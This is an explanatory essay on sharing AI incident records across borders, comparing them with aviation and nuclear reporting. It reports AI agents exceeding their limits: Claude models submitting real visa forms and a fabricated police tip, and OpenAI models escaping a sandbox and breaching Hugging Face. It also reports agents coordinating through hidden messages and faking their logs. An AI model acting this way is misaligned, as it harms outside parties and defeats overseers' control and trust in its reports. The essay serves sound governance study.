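# Sharing AI incident and near-miss records between countries as evidence of safety culture

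## What is an AI incident record, and what is it meant to show another country?

An AI incident record is a written account of one occasion on which an AI system caused harm, breached safety or security, or came close to doing so. It describes what happened, how it was discovered, what caused it and what the developer changed afterwards. Airlines, nuclear plants and their regulators have shared such records across borders for decades, mainly so that others can avoid the same failures. A government that hosts frontier AI developers (the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general-purpose models) could also share AI records to persuade other governments that its developers notice their failures and learn from them.

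That year Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, was testing whether a model could complete a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the practice copy failed to load, and the model then found the real form, a visa application, on a live State Department website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said there was one such application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The official also said that the department's systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the department on 8 October.

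### What the record contains

The company's public account came out a day later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get round limits on a browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The visa applications are of the last kind. Anthropic withholds the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public therefore learned the number of applications, their dates and what happened to them from the department's official. Even with a voluntary and fairly candid disclosure, a reader has to piece the record together from several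 sources.

Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean-language summary of the report, is the fullest secondary account of how the company found the cases. In July, Anthropic began reviewing past transcripts, the logs of what a model did in each test run. Reviewers started with cybersecurity tests in which the internet should have been off, then moved on to tests that deliberately allowed it. They found the government cases in late September, so the May application had gone unnoticed for about four months.

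Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the obstacle when it should stop. Training can teach this, because developers train models partly by rewarding success at tasks, and a model rewarded for a workaround may try workarounds elsewhere. The test conditions also contributed. Developers commonly run web-search tests on the live internet so that they can compare their models with others under the same conditions. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the instructions had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.

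Park writes that Anthropic took a corrective action, a change that should stop the same failure from recurring, by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring measures work. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the company restricted "some types of internet access" during testing. Park follows Anthropic's text more closely and is probably the better guide, but the two accounts differ on the detail a foreign official would most want to establish.

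American agencies now want more than this from developers. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, issued voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies want developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before the system runs again. A record built on those materials would let an outsider check the developer's account of the incident.

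### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm or a breach of safety or security. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard worked. A hazard is an ongoing condition that can lead to either, such as a model having live internet access and a task that does not say where to stop. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, defines "hazard" more broadly to include events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident, so an official using its definition would classify many near misses as hazards.

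The visa case is close to the line between a near miss and an incident. It looks like a near miss because nobody was harmed, though the official's account does not make clear whether a check at the department caught the forms or they just sat in a queue. But the model did leave a practice exercise and enter a live government process. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, are clearly incidents, because a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic rates the October cases as significantly less severe than these.

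Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions, and Hoefer describes "control incident", a newer term from the American agencies. The last column of the table applies each definition to the visa applications.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Do the visa applications count? |
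|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes: injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment | No |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, from a similar list with a higher bar | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" (New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition) | Mostly. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without harm, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | No |
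| AI Incident Database, a public collection | No: a "near harm event" is enough | Arguably |
| US agencies, "control incident" | No: significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls are enough | Probably |

A developer could therefore have kept quiet about the visa applications without breaking any rule based on the first three definitions. The American agencies also define a "control near-miss", an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer argues for collecting near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. Near misses are also useful to a foreign reader because a file containing only harms shows when a developer's safeguards failed but not when they held.

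Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many. Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times because a model does it slightly differently each time, which may be how one application in May became 19 in August. A register could list the episode as one incident, two or 20.

### Safety culture and confidence-building

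The phrase "safety culture" spread after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. It means an organisation's habits of looking for its own failures, reporting them and acting on them. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, gave the best-known account of it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that a safe organisation is above all an informed one, and that four kinds of culture keep it informed. In a reporting culture, people admit their errors and close calls. They will do so only in a just culture, where managers do not punish honest mistakes but everyone knows that recklessness and sabotage can still be punished. In a flexible culture, authority passes in an emergency from the usual hierarchy to whoever on the spot knows most about the problem. A learning culture draws the right conclusions from this information and carries out the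 reforms, including expensive ones.

Reason had in mind pilots, operators and maintenance crews, who know when they have made a mistake. In the visa case, nobody made that kind of mistake or reported one. Staff discovered what the model had done from the logs, months after its run finished. An AI developer's reporting culture therefore depends heavily on how many logs its staff and software read, how soon they read them, and what they look for. The record offers some evidence on that, and on learning, since it includes what the company changed. It has almost nothing on whether an Anthropic engineer could raise an awkward finding without fear, or on who has the authority to halt a test at short notice.

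Sharing such records with other states would be a confidence-building measure, a step by which states reduce fear and misreading of one another without limiting their capabilities. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including neutral countries and members of both Cold War blocs, agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. No army became smaller, but a general who saw tanks massing across the border could check whether the neighbour had announced them. That check was possible because large manoeuvres are visible from outside, whereas a near miss inside an AI company usually is not. The visa case is unusual because the State Department was the other party and could confirm the count. Even then, the confirmation came from the developer's own government, which a rival state may not regard as independent.

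### Three purposes for one report

Proposals for incident reporting often fail to distinguish between different uses of the same document. Hoefer, for instance, expects one growing body of reports to help evaluators design tests, standards bodies choose precautions, insurers judge risk, and courts separate foreseeable failures from novel ones. Records shared between countries can serve three purposes that need to be kept separate: warning others of a current danger, teaching others to avoid a failure, and proving one's own competence.

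Speed matters most in a warning. The recipient needs to know which system is in danger and what to do about it, and the causes can wait. By this standard, the visa report was poor. The State Department heard of the first application four to five months after the model filed it and one to two weeks after Anthropic discovered it, by which time the activity had stopped. The Philadelphia police had a similar complaint. In July, another Claude model sent them a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also judged the disclosures by their speed. Curi and colleagues report that it told AI companies they must disclose incidents immediately and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

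The report is much more useful as a lesson, and the delay hardly matters for that purpose. Other developers can learn from what went wrong without knowing that the form belonged to the State Department. A practice page failed to load, the internet connection was open, and there was no instruction to stop. Many of the tests Anthropic runs are public, so other laboratories that run them may have the same problem. Laboratories do seem to learn from each other's incidents. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, in the episode that led to a breach at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic began its own review of transcripts the same month, and in its July report it encouraged other laboratories to do the same.

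A reader who wants proof of competence cares far more about Anthropic's conduct than about visas, and the evidence on that is mixed. The company searched its own logs without waiting for a complaint, told the agencies, and published an unflattering account. But nobody noticed the application in May. If somebody had noticed it and closed the gap, the 19 in August would probably never have been submitted. Anthropic is still searching lower-risk logs, internal use and training environments with internet access, so nobody can yet say whether 20 is the full number. A report meant to teach others only has to describe its failure accurately, but one offered as proof of competence must also assure the reader that the developer has not left out worse failures.

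### The argument for reassurance

The case for sharing incident records as evidence of safety culture runs as follows.

1. Careful developers look harder for their own failures, and so they find more of them.
2. They record what they find and correct the causes.
3. Careless developers cannot show such a record, because they never found the failures, or will not show it, because it would embarrass them.
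4. A foreign government that sees such a record should therefore worry less about the developer behind it.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. In signalling theory, an action is evidence of an actor's quality only if a worse actor would be less likely to take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign official thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful developers show a full record 60 per cent of the time and careless ones 20 per cent. Seeing the record should raise the official's probability that the developer is careful from 50 to 75 per cent. If careless developers could produce an equally presentable record 50 per cent of the time, the probability would rise only to about 55 per cent. With the original numbers, it should fall to about 33 per cent if the developer shows nothing.

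The reporting paradox, in which an honest reporter looks less safe than a silent one, undermines step 4 of this reasoning. Officials who see 20 false visa applications may count the failures without giving credit for finding them, and so worry more. This also undermines step 3, because careful developers who expect that reaction will keep quiet too, and silence will no longer identify the careless ones.

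Differences between countries weaken step 1. One country's file may be longer than another's because its developers look harder for problems, because its rules require reports of milder events, or because its models do far more work. Unless readers can separate these causes, they can learn little from the file's length about how careful the developers are.

National security also affects step 3. If a government may remove whatever it considers sensitive before it shares a record, it can make a careless developer look respectable by removing the worst entries, or remove the details that made a careful developer's record convincing. Anthropic's October report, which omitted some information at the request of the organisations concerned, is a mild and public example.

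Step 2 also has a weakness, because a developer can announce a correction that it never makes or that does not work. Step 4 assumes that the foreign government fears accidents. A government that mainly fears what a rival will deliberately do with a well-controlled model may not be much reassured to learn how well the rival controls it.

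## How do aviation and nuclear power share incident records across borders?

Civil aviation and nuclear power exchange incident records so that engineers in one country can learn what failed in another and check whether it could fail at home. Reassuring foreign governments is not a stated aim of either exchange, so evidence on whether sharing records reassures them has to come from how the systems work and what governments did with the records. States leave military aircraft and reactors out of these exchanges.

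### Aircraft accidents under Annex 13

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, the country where an aircraft accident happens investigates it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Four other countries have a right to take part: the one that registered the aircraft, the one where the airline is based, and those that designed and manufactured the aircraft. Each may appoint an accredited representative, who joins the investigation and may bring advisers. A country that lost citizens may also send an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, on ICAO's news site, that expert may visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigators release and receive the final report.

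The airline pilots' international federation summarises the current timetable in IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026).

| Document | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Promptly | The four other countries, and ICAO if the aircraft weighs over 2,250 kg or is a turbojet |
| Preliminary report | Within 30 days | The public, if the accident has drawn wide attention |
| Draft final report | Before publication, with 30 days for comments (60 on request) | The countries entitled to take part |
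| Final report | Within 12 months if possible | The public, on the internet |
| Interim statement | Each anniversary until the final report appears | The public |
| ADREP data report | As soon as practicable after the investigation | ICAO |

Under ICAO's rules, if the responsible country neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, any of the four other countries involved may ask in writing to take over, and should go ahead if it gets no reply within 30 days. If the investigators do not release their findings, another participant may ask for consent to publish the safety problems it knows of, and may publish them if it gets no reply within 30 days. Investigators who reject another country's comments on the draft report should append them to the final version.

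The comments appended to an accident report matter most to a wary reader, because they often come from a government with the opposite interest. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX of Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa. Ethiopia investigated, and the United States took part as the country that had designed and built the aircraft. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, linked to an out-of-date version of the American comments when it should have appended the current ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board therefore published the current comments itself, and readers can compare them with the report. The Americans agreed that Boeing's flight-control software had pushed the nose down, but thought Ethiopia had said too little about how the crew responded.

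Investigators under Annex 13 may not apportion blame or liability. Their sole objective is to prevent further accidents, and ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) keeps any court or disciplinary proceedings separate from their work. The amendment history in an older edition of ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001) shows that the council first adopted the annex in 1951 but did not provide for the notification and exchange of information on incidents until 1972. The council added a statement of the investigation's objective in 1975, and in 1994 it added specific rules for notifying and investigating serious incidents, the events that nearly became accidents.

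The binding part is also small. A member state may depart from most of Annex 13 if it notifies ICAO. After an accident that kills or seriously injures someone, the treaty itself still requires the state to open an inquiry, let the country of registration send observers, and give that country the report. Everything else in the table depends on states' willingness to follow a common standard and the embarrassment of announcing that they will not.

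ICAO collects national data through Accident/Incident Data Reporting (ADREP), the last document in the table, which dates from the 1975 amendment. The investigating country fills in a standard set of codes: whether the event was an accident or an incident, its date and place, the aircraft model, the phase of flight, and a category such as loss of control or runway excursion. These codes let analysts count the same kind of event across all countries, but they contain little evidence of whether anyone learned from it. That evidence is in the full report, which includes safety recommendations and the actions already taken.

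### Near misses and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

Unlike with an accident, the crew may be the only people who know about a near miss. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport outside Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. United had warned its own pilots but, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

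The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, but asked the space agency NASA to run it. NASA quotes the FAA's reasoning that if another agency received the raw reports, reporters would stay anonymous and more information would come in. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers may all send reports, and reporting is voluntary.

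NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it reveals a current danger, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix the problem. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to repaint an X larger and closer to the runway. Analysts combine several reports of one event into a single record, and sometimes telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. They then cut off the strip with the reporter's name and address, return it as proof of submission, remove anything else that could identify the person, and destroy the original. Reports that analysts select for full study enter a database that anyone in the world can search.

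In return, if a pilot reports a violation, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. The report must reach NASA within ten days of the violation or of when the pilot should have noticed it. The FAA may still record the violation. The waiver protects people who make honest mistakes, roughly in line with James Reason's idea of a just culture.

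In the early years NASA received about 400 reports a month. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) gives 11,992 for June 2026, and the total has passed 2.3 million. Reporting has become easier and more habitual, and airlines now forward reports electronically from their own programmes, so the monthly count has risen about 30-fold since 1976 without American flying becoming 30 times more dangerous. Over one short period the count did follow the amount of flying, falling from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

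A foreign government would find NASA's archive candid but hard to check. NASA does not verify the reports, and the anonymity that makes pilots willing to write them means nobody else can verify them once the originals are gone. NASA staff ran about 230 custom searches between 2014 and 2023, and only six were for foreign requesters, although other foreign readers may have used the public database directly. The system's design has spread more widely than its reports. Britain set up its own confidential system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997, and ICAO now has a standard on voluntary reporting.

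### A nuclear event, from plant to published lesson

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) belongs jointly to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for civil nuclear energy, and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD. According to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*, it dates from 1980 and had 37 participating countries in 2022. The NEA had started an exchange in 1978, and in 1983 the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power programmes. Participants include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Ukraine and Iran.

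Suppose a backup diesel generator fails during a routine test because the manufacturer made a spare part incorrectly. The plant's operator reports the failure to the national regulator under that country's rules, and a national coordinator decides whether it is of interest abroad. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) describes the next steps. If the matter is urgent, the coordinator can circulate a short preliminary report within a month. The main report follows, with a narrative, the direct causes, a root-cause analysis if there is one, the corrective actions, the lessons, and searchable codes. It goes into a password-protected database, and users in other countries get an email when it is posted.

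After a report is shared, its readers decide how to use it. In Germany, the technical organisation GRS checks whether each lesson applies to German plants and drafts recommendations where it does, according to its department head in the IAEA's *Report on Safety Lessons Learned from Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences Worldwide*. Brazilian researchers filtered the database for reactors like their own and found 293 events from 2010 to 2019, roughly a third of those added in that decade (Vital, 2020). The national coordinators meet once a year to discuss recent events. Every few years the two agencies publish a "Blue Book" of general lessons, which is all that the public normally sees. According to the diesel generator section of the 2015–2017 edition, faulty replacement parts are more common for older models.

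Both agencies justify the restricted access by saying that it encourages openness among specialists. Under OECD rules, a country without a nuclear plant may read the reports as an observer only if it agrees to submit its own once it has a plant.

Members submitted 246 reports in 2015–2017, or 82 a year. Nuclear Engineering International puts the number of operating power reactors at 443 at the end of 2019, little changed since 2017. That works out to about one report per reactor every five and a half years. Plants have far more events than that, since American operators alone send their regulator a few hundred formal event reports a year. Coordinators select events for the database by their teaching value, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a country's lack of reports. The country may have had no instructive failures, or its coordinator may be short of staff or cautious.

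Contributions are also uneven. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, an undated textbook chapter, says that countries often report out of proportion to the number of plants they run, and blames problems of local organisation. The yearly total of reports peaked at 231 in 1985 and had dropped to 77 by 2018, although more reactors were running by then. The most recent sign of activity is a coordinators' meeting near Paris in autumn 2025, where 35 participants from 23 countries gave more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems*. NEA and IAEA do not use the figures to compare countries, and they warn that neither the number of reports nor a change in it indicates how safely anyone operates. A separate tool, the INES scale, rates the severity of single events for the public.

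### Research reactors and the operators' own exchange

The IAEA runs a similar system for research reactors, the small reactors that universities and laboratories use for experiments, training and making medical isotopes. It began in 1997 and has 62 participating countries, more than the 54 that operate such reactors, because some joined while planning their first. IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback Helps to Strengthen Research Reactors Safety* counts nearly 240 reports from 225 reactors since the system began, which is about nine a year, or one per reactor every 25 years.

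*The IAEA Incident Reporting System for Research Reactors*, by Duane Hardesty, who was the American coordinator at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives an example of a record. A reactor was running in pulses when a temperature instrument that fed a safety setting failed, and the reactor exceeded one of its licensed limits. The record is also coded to show that part of the equipment did not match its design, that the problem had happened before, and that it could affect other reactors of the type. National rules did not require the operator to report any of this, but it told the regulator as a courtesy, and the regulator's coordinator passed it on. A foreign coordinator could learn something about safety culture from that courtesy, since a careless operator would have had an easy excuse to say nothing. However, only the coordinators, their deputies and some IAEA staff can open the record.

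Nuclear operators also share records without going through governments. Companies from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, in response to Chernobyl. Its members exchange event reports confidentially and send teams of their staff to review one another's plants. Reviewers see control rooms and maintenance logs as well as the reports the plant has chosen to write. The findings go to the operator and stay inside the association, so foreign governments do not see the exchange that probably reveals the most about a plant's competence.

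### The lesson that did not reach Chernobyl

The Soviet record shows that a failure can be known without anyone learning from it. The Chernobyl reactors were a Soviet type called RBMK, whose control rods slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below it, with a column of water underneath. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite displaced that water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. In some conditions, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore raise the power.

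*The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), which draws on two Soviet inquiries, describes earlier warnings about the reactor's design. On 30 November 1975, an accident at the Leningrad plant released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. A commission that met the following year recognised that the reactor's design was at fault and called for a faster shutdown system, but nobody had built one by 1986. Managers of other RBMK plants never learned the real cause. They were told to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but not why. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread, and they let the number fall below 15 on the night of the accident.

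The rod flaw came to light late in 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The chief designer wrote to every RBMK plant saying that restrictions on raising the rods would follow, but they never came. The IAEA's advisers concluded that people had apparently forgotten the matter. Secrecy can explain the Leningrad case but not the Ignalina one, where the warning went to every plant that needed it but no corrective action followed. On 26 April 1986 the operators of Unit 4 lowered almost all the rods at once from their top position, which probably contributed decisively to the explosion.

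Other countries have similarly failed to learn from earlier incidents. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators misread what was happening. A reactor from the same maker went through the same sequence at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and its core partly melted. The Soviet Union did not act on the published lessons of Three Mile Island.

The Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl accident until instruments at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments agreed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to tell the IAEA and any country at risk, without delay, about an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border. This convention provides for warnings but requires nothing about root causes. Article 19 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires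 each party to collect and analyse operating experience, act on the results, and share important lessons with other countries' operators and regulators.

### Did the records ever reassure a government?

The closest thing to a test of whether sharing records is evidence of safety culture took place in Vienna in August 1986. Soviet scientists described the Chernobyl accident to a large audience of foreign experts, in detail and with some damage to national pride. They blamed a series of violations by the operators and left out the flaw in the control rods. The IAEA's advisory group found the explanation "plausible" and did not look for alternatives. In the foreword to its report on the meeting, the IAEA thanked the participants for a "searching inquiry". The Soviet account was frank about the operators, and the IAEA treated it as frank about the whole accident.

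The Soviet account did not hold up for long. The Soviet team had also handed over data, including the rod positions and power distribution before the explosion. Western analysts who ran the data through their own models had difficulty reproducing the surge the Soviet scientists had described, so they looked for another mechanism and proposed the rod effect. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. The foreign experts caught the omission because they had enough raw data to simulate the accident and knew enough physics to do it.

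Greater openness after the Chernobyl accident did not make foreign governments more comfortable. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says in *Chernobyl Accident 1986* that the accident led to major changes in cooperation between the industries of East and West. Western governments learned far more about RBMK reactors, paid for safety upgrades, and pressed for the reactors to close. The European Union made closing the Ignalina plant a condition of Lithuania's membership, and the last reactor there shut down in 2009. Engineers at Ignalina had helped to discover the flaw, but this did not change the EU's position because it objected to the reactors' design.

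Rivals such as India and Pakistan, or Russia and Ukraine, take part in the same incident database, so governments evidently do not think that sharing technical failures with an adversary does them much harm. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, states also submit national reports and answer one another's questions at regular review meetings. Governments can judge one another's competence this way, but they examine each country's whole system of regulation, and incident records are a small part of it.

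In aviation, too, governments that need assurance about one another's competence send assessors, and they use incident records mainly to learn what might break. The FAA judges whether another country supervises its airlines properly by assessing that country's aviation authority against ICAO standards on licensing, flight operations and airworthiness. The assessment does not cover Annex 13, the ICAO standards on accident and incident investigation. ICAO also runs its own audits.

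*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares American reporting systems in nine fields, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines, pesticides, railways and dams. It finds that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. People who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. A foreign government that reads a record to judge the country that wrote it is using it much more for accountability than for learning, and a national coordinator who expected this would choose reports differently. Reports to IRS and NASA's system may be candid partly because nobody uses them to grade anyone.

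### What made the exchanges work, and what AI lacks

Countries read each other's aviation and nuclear incident records because they use the same equipment. Airlines in a hundred countries fly the same few types of aircraft, and a fault in one type of pump matters to every nuclear plant that uses it. AI developers also have some methods in common, since they train their models in similar ways and run many of the same public tests, but their fixes are harder to transfer. A redesigned valve can go into every plant that uses the old one, whereas training an unwanted behavior out of one developer's model doesn't remove it from a competitor's model.

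Nuclear operators also share a commercial interest in each other's safety. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors in which nothing had gone wrong. A utility in Ohio and one in Korea do not compete for customers, and each stands to lose if the other has an accident. A disaster might hurt all AI developers too, but they compete directly, and a report of how a model bypassed a safeguard can reveal how capable it is or show an attacker what to try. Aircraft makers are also rivals, but aviation makes cooperation an obligation, so the US government takes part in investigations of Boeing accidents whether or not Airbus might benefit from the findings.

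Every IRS report is backed by a regulator that licenses the plant and can inspect or close it. The coordinator who sends the report to the IAEA in Vienna passes on what the operator already had to disclose at home, or had good reason to. The American agencies' October 2026 guidance on AI incidents is voluntary, and most of the legal definitions of an incident require that harm has occurred, so an American coordinator for AI would depend heavily on what developers chose to disclose.

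Aviation can also check how much its reporting systems miss, because many people see the same event. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's records, and other channels regularly add to or confirm the main one's records. Information about AI incidents is spread among developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users, and no comparable set of channels collects it. Wei and Heim also judge that AI incident investigation is immature, so even a willing developer has no accepted method for establishing a cause.

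A government that hides one of the worst aviation or nuclear accidents can also expect to be found out, because families ask about an airliner that does not arrive and fallout sets off alarms in neighboring countries. Most AI incidents leave no such trace outside the developer's logs. Even the State Department, which had the false visa applications in its own system, learned where they had come from only when Anthropic told it.

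## Which AI incidents are recorded and reported today?

In July 2026, the AI-hosting company Hugging Face caught and expelled an intruder that turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, so evidence of this incident exists outside its developer's logs. Authorities in California and Brussels have since had to deal with the case under their own reporting rules, which makes it a good test of what those rules cover.

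### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. OpenAI says they then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

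The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that agents left secret messages for one another on a board inside OpenAI's systems and that some faked parts of their own activity logs. Citing a later outside investigation, it says around 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack.

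Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that the two companies described the attack differently. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that ran code inside its data-processing system. Both descriptions may be true of the same attack, but a reader could not reconcile them from the first announcements. The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it publishes.

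OpenAI later published a technical report and let two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A foreign official would ask about these things to judge safety culture, so even this unusually open record offers little evidence about it.

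### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require frontier AI developers to report incidents. Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

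A reporting threshold is the severity an event must reach before a rule requires a report. Most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. An analysis by the California State Assembly explains catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No such harm occurred at Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer, even without such harm, but not if the deception happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED interprets that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. This is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking rather than faked logs. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to decide that the faked logs showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

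SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Unlike SB 53, it would also have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the breach it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

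Even a report that qualified would give readers little information. Under the reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident arose from internal use of a model. It need not ask how the developer found the problem, what caused it or what has changed since, all of which a reader would need to assess safety culture.

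The state may pass these notices to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The copies legislators receive may omit whatever companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The public cannot obtain the notices through records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymous, combined information, from which a foreign official might learn how many incidents California reviewed but not which developers had them. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

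A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If no event has met the threshold, neither careful nor careless developers will have filed any reports.

### Reporting rules in America, Europe and China

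The table compares California's SB 53 with the other main rules. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act explicitly cover AI developers. China's measures are general cybersecurity rules that apply to anyone who runs a network there.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses? | Internal testing? | Can foreign governments see reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
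| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Only the deception case | Yes, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | Not on the law's list of recipients |
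| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | The state, through a new office in its Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California | No known route |
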